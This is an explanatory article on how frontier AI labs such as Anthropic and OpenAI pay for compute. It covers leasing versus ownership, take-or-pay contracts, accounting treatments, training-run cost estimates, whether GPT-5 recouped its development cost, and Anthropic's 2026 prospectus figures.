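# Can frontier AI labs afford repeated retraining without owning their data centres?

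## How AI companies pay for computing power

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All of them depend on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These chips run by the hundred thousand in data centres. People in the industry call the use of the chips and the buildings around them "compute", and measure it in money, chip-hours, arithmetic operations or gigawatts of electric power.

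Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. A lab that rents has to pay its data-centre landlords and cloud suppliers, often under multi-year contracts, and fund new models from the same income.

### Why the spending recurs

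A trained model keeps working but earns less over time, because customers can switch when a rival releases a better model or an equally good one at a lower price, and few contracts stop them. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). By June, some business customers were already looking into cheaper models (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). A lab that stopped training would immediately save a great deal of money but would then lose its customers, probably quite quickly.

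A lab pays for two kinds of compute. R&D compute is used to make models: experiments, data generation, failed runs, and the final training run that produces a released model. Serving compute, also called inference, is used to answer users' requests. Serving compute rises and falls with use, while management decides how much R&D compute to buy, partly in response to what competitors are buying. R&D can be the larger expense. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending to research and training, though this is an outside estimate that rests partly on press reports. The same accelerators can usually do both jobs, so a lab can move chips from one to the other as demand changes. The split in a company's accounts therefore depends partly on how it chooses to divide the cost of shared hardware.

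### What there is to own

The building, equipment and operation of a data centre can each come from a different company. A developer holds the land, puts up the building and connects the power. A buyer fills the building with accelerators and networking gear. An operator keeps the place cool and replaces failed parts. The equipment makes up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A lab that leased a building and bought its own chips would therefore own most of the data centre, measured by cost, without owning any real estate.

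Contracts for chips, power and buildings also differ in length. Anthropic leases chips from the chip designer Broadcom for five years, while some of its power and building contracts run for twenty. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's prospectus (Form S-1), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. On those terms, Anthropic will still be paying for power after several generations of chips have been replaced.

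### From hourly rental to full ownership

The simplest arrangement is to rent AI chips from a cloud company by the hour and stop at will. The cloud company has paid for everything in advance, often with borrowed money, and bears the loss if demand falls, while the customer bears the risk of price changes. Epoch AI puts the rent of an H100, the Nvidia chip the industry usually uses for comparison, at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 through 2024, on one-year terms. By May 2026, prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% within the year.

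Reserving capacity for longer usually lowers the price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company named this spending as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss for the quarter (unaudited).

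How binding a reservation is depends on its exit clause. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two data-centre clusters, but either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026). The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic was firmly committed to only about $4 billion, the amount due during the notice period. SpaceX had already paid for the buildings and chips and carried most of the risk that demand would fall. Anthropic could lose the capacity if SpaceX wanted its chips back.

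Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion under such contracts, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), though it pays only as they deliver the capacity. These three companies are hyperscalers, the largest cloud owners. Smaller and newer companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, also rent out accelerators and often borrow to buy them. In either case, the cloud company pays upfront and does the borrowing, while the lab bears the loss if demand is weak. If the lab cannot pay, the loss falls on the cloud company, which still has the chips and the debt but no customer renting the capacity.

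A lab can also lease the building and the chips separately, without going through a cloud company. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a version that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the site, and Anthropic leases the chips for five years. The landlord and the chip owner pay the upfront costs, and both may borrow against the rent the lab has promised. One financing vehicle that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The lab bears the loss from falling demand until the leases end, and if it defaults, the guarantor has to pay the lenders.

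The lab may end up borrowing as well, by deferring rent. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (in effect, IOUs) instead of cash rent for chips. Contracts attached to the prospectus show that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic pays by adding it to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a dollar of rent deferred for five years becomes a debt of about $1.56.

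If the lab buys the chips and leases only the building, it must pay most of the cost upfront, from cash or loans. The landlord still pays for the shell and the power connection. The lab bears the full risk that its chips lose value, whether because demand falls or a better chip comes out. In return, it avoids paying a profit to a separate chip owner and can keep using the chips for as long as their output is worth more than the electricity they use.

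A full owner such as Google pays the full cost up front, from the profits of its other businesses or from borrowing, and bears the whole loss if demand falls. It can put idle chips to other uses, though. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes sales to outside customers. In a slump, an owner that paid in cash earns a poor return on money it has already spent, while a lab with take-or-pay contracts still has payments to make.

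### How the arrangements appear in accounts

The same accelerators can show up in quite different places in a company's accounts, depending on the contract.

| Arrangement | Before the capacity is ready | While the lab has it |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cloud use | Nothing | Operating cost, as the lab uses it |
| Reserved or take-or-pay capacity | Minimum payments, in the notes to the accounts | Operating cost, including for minimums the lab does not use |
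| Leased chips or building | Future rent, in the notes | A lease liability and a matching asset on the balance sheet; the cost spreads over the term |
| Owned chips or building | Purchase orders, in the notes | Capital expenditure when the lab pays; then depreciation, a share of the price charged as a cost each year |

Accountants generally treat a contract as a lease if it gives the customer control of particular machines for a period, even when the parties call it a cloud service.

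Committed spending is the sum of future payments a company has already contracted to make, and much of it is disclosed only in the notes to the financial statements. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense and only $482 million of capital expenditure. At the end of June, it had about $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the unaudited figures. The total had reached $900.9 billion by the November 10 amendment, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

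Reported profit depends heavily on how it is measured. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year, but Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that $72.4 billion of it came from non-cash changes in the value of financial instruments. The operating loss was $693 million. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out chosen items such as pay in shares, was a profit of $1.62 billion. Tully calculated free cash flow, meaning cash from operations minus capital expenditure, at about $3.45 billion. All these figures are valid, but free cash flow comes closest to showing whether a lab can pay its bills. It can make companies that lease look healthier than they are, because under some leases much of the rent counts as repayment of debt, which the measure excludes.

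### Run-rate revenue and the $100 sale

Labs often publicise run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which gives a run rate of $67.8 billion, but it booked only $33.2 billion in the nine months to September. For a company growing this fast, the run rate far exceeds the money received. Booked revenue also differs from cash, because a company books revenue when it delivers the service, and the customer may have paid months earlier or may not have paid yet.

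Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference using the example of a customer who pays $100 for a lab's model through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's cut as an expense (the gross method), whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (the net method). The choice depends on whether the lab is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the product and is responsible for delivering it, or an agent for someone else. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

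Gross and net reporting give different margins for the same cash. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, and the lab pays $40 for the compute to serve the request. If the lab and the provider split the remaining $60 equally, the lab keeps $30. (Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic gives its partners around half of the gross margin on such sales.) Under gross reporting, the lab has revenue of $100 and a serving margin, the share of revenue left after serving compute alone, of 60%. Under net reporting, it has revenue of $70 and a serving margin of 43%. Under its terms with Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models and paid for none of the compute, so the same sale would have brought it $20 of revenue and no serving cost.

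OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently enough to make comparisons misleading. Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Mills traced that figure to an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, and gave a figure of $50 billion using OpenAI's own method. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that Anthropic's run-rate figures are also not directly comparable with the revenue of most listed software companies.

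### The cash condition

Underneath the accounting, a lab survives a year if it does not run out of money. Let *R* be the cash it collects from customers in the year, *S* what it pays for serving compute, *D* what it pays for R&D compute, and *O* all other costs, including wages, partners' cuts, interest and loan repayments. Let *F* be new outside money from selling shares or borrowing, and *C* the cash in hand at the start. Then

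> *R* − *S* − *D* − *O* + *F* + *C* ≥ 0

If the lab buys chips, their price counts towards *S* or *D* in the year it pays, however slowly its accounts depreciate them. *F* can be very large. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. A lab can meet the condition for years on outside money alone, so meeting it is weak evidence that the business is viable. The answers to three narrower questions are better evidence.

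Serving customers is profitable if *R* − *S* is above zero. If it is negative, each new customer loses the lab money. Companies more often publish a gross margin, which subtracts every cost they classify as part of delivering the product, and they have some freedom over which costs to include.

**Does income also cover R&D compute?** It does if *R* − *S* − *D* − *O* is at least zero. A lab that falls short may still be a sensible investment if its next model will earn more than the last. But R&D compute is a yearly cost that a lab cannot stop paying for long, and a profit calculated "apart from training" leaves it out.

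**Could the lab meet its fixed payments if growth slowed?** Let *M* be the compute payments the lab has already contracted to make in a year. It can shift chips between serving and research, but it cannot cut its total compute spending, *S* + *D*, below *M*. Suppose a lab has revenue of $10 billion and spends $4 billion on serving compute, $4 billion on R&D compute and $1 billion on everything else. It passes the first two tests with $1 billion to spare. Expecting revenue to double, it signs take-or-pay contracts for $14 billion of compute in the following year, when its other costs will be $2 billion. If revenue reaches $20 billion, it has $4 billion left over. If revenue grows by only 20%, it is $4 billion short, and investors are likely to be less willing to cover the gap when growth has slowed.

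Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. The company attributed this to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If revenue falls short of expectations, those fixed costs take up a larger share of it. The $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026 is already slightly more than the $67.8 billion that Anthropic would collect by selling at its third-quarter pace for a year, and it must also pay salaries.

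## What a frontier model costs to train, and whether GPT-5 earned it back

Labs measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. To turn operations into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

> cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves, which is well under 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

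A training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips working for 90 days, if each chip does some 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% utilisation). At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $170 million. That price is an assumption, towards the upper end of the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu allow for, and every extra 50 cents adds about $35 million. This is a small job for a large lab. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s around the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a fleet that size could finish the run in under two days if the run could use every chip.

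Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with even less compute, using fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and added that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

The disclosure covers only "most" models, which may not include the largest. In the LessWrong discussion following *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more training compute and still fit the statement. Training one of them with 3×10²⁶ operations, a hypothetical figure Nesov used for Fable 5.0, would cost about $520 million on the assumptions above.

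The other gap concerns the kind of training. A model first learns to predict text, in pretraining, and then attempts tasks in reinforcement learning, where a grader rewards the good attempts. Anthropic's figure covers both, according to backslashN, and an operation costs more in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. If half of the 10²⁶ operations ran at 10% utilisation, the bill would rise from $170 million to about $440 million. But Anthropic trains largely on newer chips than the H100, and these usually do more work per dollar. A reasonable guess for a typical 2026 Claude model is a few hundred million dollars at most, and no one outside the company can estimate it much more precisely.

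### The rest of the R&D bill

A few hundred million dollars is small compared with what labs spend on R&D compute. The most detailed breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September and journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The press reported $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to estimate actual spending in 2024, then added the training cost to get $5 billion of R&D compute.

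Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and a training time of 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with every input at the low end and $1.2 billion with every input at the high end.

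All the final training runs together cost roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. That share would be about 12% if OpenAI had spread its research cost over one year and about 8% over three, so the guess about accounting makes little difference.

The other 90% went on R&D compute that wasn't tied to a named product. Frontier labs don't know in advance which methods will work, so they also have to pay to test methods that fail.

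Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese labs that disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of spending on R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Their share of computing operations would be higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. Still, the estimates would have to be off by a very large amount for final runs to be the main expense at any of the three.

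Anthropic's accounts are at least consistent with this. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A $170 million run equals about 2% of that total. Headline training costs often leave out the rest of the R&D. For example, the Chinese lab DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for its V3 model covered only the final run.

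Training less often would save a lab little. If final runs use a tenth of its R&D compute, skipping every second one would cut that compute by about 5%. Most of the cost is in the research programme, and cutting that back would leave the lab with worse methods for its next model.

### How training costs have grown

The best-known historical estimate is in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024), which covers the models that had used the most compute since 2016. Cottier and colleagues estimated which chips each developer used and for how long, then priced the runs in more than one way. For owned hardware, they added the cost of electricity to the value that the chips, servers and networking lost during training. For rented hardware, they multiplied chip-hours by cloud prices.

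Training GPT-4 in 2022 cost OpenAI about $40 million if calculated for owned hardware, or about $78 million at cloud prices. A lab that owned its chips would not have saved the whole difference, because it would have had to pay for them in full upfront and keep them in use after the run. Calculated for owned hardware, the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

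For a while the trend held. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $78 million gives about $450 million two years later, close to the $390 million or so for GPT-4.5. Two more years would give $2.6 billion in 2026, and most of the year's Claude models cost nowhere near that. OpenAI had already left the trend with GPT-5, whose final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI. (The largest unreleased models may still be on the trend, which was always about the most expensive runs. Labs don't publish what those cost.)

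One reason is that labs found they could improve a model more cheaply with reinforcement learning than by pretraining a bigger one. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) takes these figures from Kaplan's article. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Test settings varied between models, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is not small. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of these gains, and it lets a lab release a better model without repeating the pretraining.

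Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was also in a hurry with GPT-5 because competitors were close, and a larger run would have taken longer. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the later stages of training.

Total spending rose even though the final run cost less. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to more than $8 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. Anthropic's spending on all compute and infrastructure, including serving, went from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this is growth of about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The cost of a named model's final run is no longer a fair guide to how fast a lab's costs are rising.

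### Old capabilities get cheaper while new ones get dearer

People who say that AI training is becoming much cheaper are often right about the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, or capability tier, while people who say it is becoming much more expensive are often right about the cost of reaching a level that no model has reached before.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given tier fell about sixfold a year. They combined many tests into a single scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. The best models rose by about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, where the work was done, they then used a statistical analysis to separate the part of the rise due to more training compute from the part due to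 better methods.

Suppose a frontier lab's final training run costs $100 million this year, its spending grows 2.4-fold a year, the historical rate, and training methods improve sixfold a year.

| Tier | Cost this year | Cost next year | Cost the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, today's frontier | **$100 million** | $17 million | $3 million |
| B, next year's frontier | $1,440 million | **$240 million** | $40 million |
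| C, the frontier after that | $20,700 million | $3,460 million | **$576 million** |

The figures in bold, which show what the frontier lab pays, go up, while the cost along each row goes down. A rival willing to be a year behind pays $17 million for an equivalent of the model that cost the leader $100 million, so the leader has about a year in which few others can match its model. After that, it has to have tier B ready or cut its prices.

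The sixfold rate is uncertain. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it was. The rate also covers only training compute, not the cost of discovering the methods. The leader pays for failed experiments, many of which a follower can skip by learning which ideas worked from publications, from rumour or by training on the leader's outputs. A follower's saving in total R&D could therefore be larger than the table suggests. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in the share of R&D compute that went to final runs, which should be higher at companies that copy more. MiniMax fitted the pattern, but Z.ai didn't.

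### Amodei's argument that each model pays for itself

If the next model always costs more than the last, a lab could make money on every model and still report a loss every year. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, making this argument in an interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. In Amodei's example, a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. But in 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion on the next model. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on its successor.

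| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the company's loss grows about tenfold a year. If the company kept its training budget at $10 billion in 2026, the model trained in 2025 would bring in $20 billion, leaving a $10 billion profit.

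The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why a loss at a growing lab doesn't by itself prove that the business is bad. Suppose a model earns *m* dollars from customers over its life, after serving costs, for each dollar the lab spent developing it, and the next model costs *g* times as much to develop. The model pays for itself if *m* is above 1. The lab can fund the next model out of income only if *m* is above *g*, even if it has no other expenses. In Amodei's example, *m* is 2 and *g* is 10, so investors have to supply 80% of the cost of each new model.

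Real models may not have an *m* of 2. Amodei's example leaves out serving costs for simplicity. If a model's revenue is twice its training cost, the lab must keep at least half of that revenue after paying for serving to break even. At a 30% serving margin, the $200 million in revenue would leave $60 million, and the lab would lose $40 million on the model.

Whether a model earned back its cost also depends on what "costs $100 million" includes. If it means only the final training run, and final runs are a tenth of R&D compute, the research behind the model cost closer to $1 billion. Counting only the final run can therefore make an unprofitable model look profitable.

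To earn the promised profit at the end, the lab must also be able to stop increasing its training budget without losing customers. That could happen if every lab slowed down together, perhaps because larger models were no longer much better. A lab that slowed down alone would be selling tier A while its competitors sold tier B.

### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the argument on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. They chose OpenAI because more of its finances had leaked to the press than any other lab's. They couldn't separate GPT-5 from OpenAI's other products because the company's figures cover the whole business. Instead, they counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, including ChatGPT subscriptions and older models, until GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. All of the figures are outside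 estimates, and the ones here come from the paper's March 2026 revision.

| Item | August to December 2025 | How Sevilla and colleagues estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion | Steady growth from about $1 billion a month in July to $1.7 billion in December |
| Serving compute | $4.3 billion | Reported cost for the whole year, divided in proportion to revenue |
| Staff outside R&D | $1.2 billion | 40% of all pay, including shares |
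| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2 billion | 2024 spending, multiplied by 1.6 to 2 |

After paying for serving compute, OpenAI had about $2 billion left, a margin of about 30%. (Sevilla and colleagues call this a gross margin, but they subtract little besides compute, so it is close to a serving margin.) After its other costs, it had nothing left. Microsoft was also entitled to about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, under an agreement that neither company had confirmed in detail. That would cost OpenAI another $1.2 billion, partly offset by payments from Microsoft.

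The 30% margin includes the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, who took between 40% and 50% of OpenAI's serving compute. Without them, serving would have cost about $2.4 billion and the margin on paying customers would have been about 60%. OpenAI can't simply drop the free users, since many paying customers start out as free ones, and it had begun to show advertisements to some free users. But the low margin in late 2025 came largely from the decision to give the product away, and it isn't evidence that paying customers cost more to serve than they bring in.

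### What GPT-5 cost to develop

The development cost is harder to estimate. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's R&D spending for 2025 at about $15 billion: $8.3 billion for compute, $4.6 billion for staff, $1 billion for data, and the rest for networking, offices and other expenses. There is no clear way to decide how much of that belongs to GPT-5, so they counted only what OpenAI spent between the release of its previous major model, o3, on 16 April and the release of GPT-5 in August, about $5.3 billion.

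On those figures, GPT-5 earned back about 40% of its development cost in its four months as the main model, and *m* was about 0.4.

Counting only four months of R&D leaves out some of what GPT-5 cost, because OpenAI had worked on it for much longer and earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably contributed. But it also includes some work that will have gone into later models. For GPT-5 to break even in four months, its fair share of R&D would have to be no more than about $2 billion, or 13% of what OpenAI spent in the year. That seems too low for the company's main product, though nobody can prove it.

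Counting only the final run reverses the verdict. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so it probably cost less than about $400 million. OpenAI was making about $500 million a month after serving costs, which would have paid for the run within the first month. People probably disagree about whether models pay for themselves mainly because they define the cost differently. Amodei's argument holds for GPT-5 only if the cost excludes the research behind the final run. Including that research gives a better measure of whether a lab can keep going, because the final run can't happen without it.

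The revenue side is uncertain too. Sevilla and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations of plausible inputs and estimated a serving margin of 25% to 45%, with 90% confidence. Their first version, in January, had put the margin at about 50%, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin* reported at the time, but they lowered it after getting new information about serving costs. The old estimate lies outside the new interval, so that interval may not cover every source of error. But even at 50%, OpenAI would have kept only about $3 billion, well short of $5.3 billion.

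### How long GPT-5 would have needed

More time before a successor replaced GPT-5 could have changed the verdict more than any of these corrections. At $500 million a month after serving costs, GPT-5 would have needed between ten and eleven months to earn back $5.3 billion. A margin of 45% would have cut that to about eight months, and one of 25% would have stretched it to fourteen. OpenAI's sales were also growing, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the company kept about $600 million after serving costs in December 2025 and $700 million in February 2026. If GPT-5 had earned those amounts itself, with no successor, it would have broken even after about nine months.

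GPT-5 didn't have nine months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.2 in what it reportedly called a "code red". Sevilla and colleagues treated GPT-5.2 as a new model because it had a later knowledge cutoff and OpenAI said it had a new architecture. If it is instead counted as a continuation of GPT-5, the two models had together earned about $4 billion after serving costs by early March 2026, but the update had raised total development costs to more than $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought three more months might be enough to close the gap. At February's pace it would take a little over four, and longer if OpenAI paid for another update, as it was likely to.

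These break-even times account only for revenue and serving costs. If OpenAI also pays its sales staff, support staff and lawyers from that revenue, GPT-5 would never have broken even at late-2025 margins, because nothing was left for R&D. Sevilla and colleagues reply that such costs usually grow more slowly than revenue, which is true of most software companies but was still a forecast for OpenAI.

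Even if GPT-5 had broken even, it would not have paid for its successor. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's R&D spending was growing 2.3-fold a year, or about 1.3-fold every four months. With a new main model every four months, each would have to earn about $1.30 after serving costs for every dollar spent developing it, to cover R&D on the next. GPT-5 earned about 40 cents. OpenAI could make up the difference by keeping models on sale longer, earning more from each user, or slowing the growth of its research. Until then, investors had to supply the money. Sevilla and colleagues point out that investors were patient with Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. OpenAI spent almost half that much on R&D in 2025 alone, and Epoch AI reports that it committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times as much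 as the year before.

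## Anthropic's accounts: revenue, compute cost and margin

Anthropic is easier to judge than OpenAI because its prospectus contains its accounts. The first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October, gave results to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Anthropic amended the document again on 17 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each by 20 November. The latest results are those to the end of September.

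US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, so auditors have checked the totals for 2025. Nobody has audited the 2026 figures. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so the audited annual accounts show only operating losses.

The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and all are unaudited.

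| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.73 | 3.4 | 72% | −1.67 | about −0.6 |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | 5.6 | 48% | +0.97 | about 2.2 |
| First half | 16.29 | 8.95 | 55% | −0.69 | 1.62 |
| Third quarter | 16.96 | 9.8 | 58% | −0.57 | about 2.5 |
| Nine months | 33.24 | 18.8 | 56% | −1.26 | about 4.1 |

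Revenue and operating results come from Rijo, and the half-year compute bill comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third-quarter compute figure is 58% of revenue, the share given in Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). The first quarter is the half-year minus the second quarter. Adjusted income for the second quarter is the company's published margin multiplied by revenue, so it could be off by about $50 million.

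Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter. It had told investors to expect a profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Futurum Group.

### Who pays, and how firmly

At the end of September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months. A year earlier it had 950, according to Tully. More than 1,900 had spent over $1 million, and about 250 had spent over $10 million.

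Most of the growth seems to have come from customers who were already there. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers it had a year ago now pay about nine times as much as they did then, after subtracting those who left. Third-quarter revenue was a little over twelve times what it had been a year before. If the 900% applied to all of Anthropic's sales, the older customers would account for roughly three-quarters of that revenue. (This is a rough calculation, since companies choose which customers to count.)

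A customer that has increased its spending ninefold in a year can probably cut it quickly too. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales that it had not yet delivered, according to Kahn, which is less than it sold in the second quarter. The company has been trying to get large customers to sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In return, they pay less per token, the fragment of text that labs use as a pricing unit.

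Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by 144% the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. The price cuts may also have led people to use Claude more.

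Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to Anthropic's products. Several versions of Claude Opus had been unpopular, some customers were unhappy about how long Anthropic kept their data when they used Fable, and OpenAI's competing Astra model was good. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Williams raised the more worrying possibility that the market for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was close to saturation.

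October's figures are evidence against saturation, at least for now. The Milwaukee Sun reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of the month, $10 billion more than in September. That is monthly growth of about 14%, which would compound to 48% over three months, almost exactly the third quarter's rate. So growth was no longer slowing in October, but it had not returned to the spring's pace.

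### The compute efficiency ratio

Anthropic publishes a measure of how well its income covers its computing bill:

> compute efficiency = revenue ÷ compute and infrastructure expense

The compute bill includes both serving and R&D. At a ratio of 1, revenue covers that bill but leaves nothing to pay staff.

Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute cost was about 0.5 in the first half of 2025. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑*, reported that compute costs rose by 382% and revenue by 1,127% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Working backwards from the latest figures gives a ratio of 0.68 for the third quarter of 2025. Tully gives two figures for the fourth quarter, 67 cents of revenue per dollar of compute and a ratio of 0.69. The ratio rose to about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.08 in the second, then fell to about 1.7 in the third.

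Anthropic needs a ratio of revenue to compute cost well above 1 to make a profit, because it has other costs. In the second and third quarters, these were 27% to 33% of revenue, excluding share-based pay and other items left out of the company's adjusted figures. On that basis, Anthropic needed a ratio of 1.4 to 1.5 to break even. Including those items, it needed about 1.8. The ratio in the third quarter was 1.7, which is why Anthropic could report both an adjusted profit and an operating loss.

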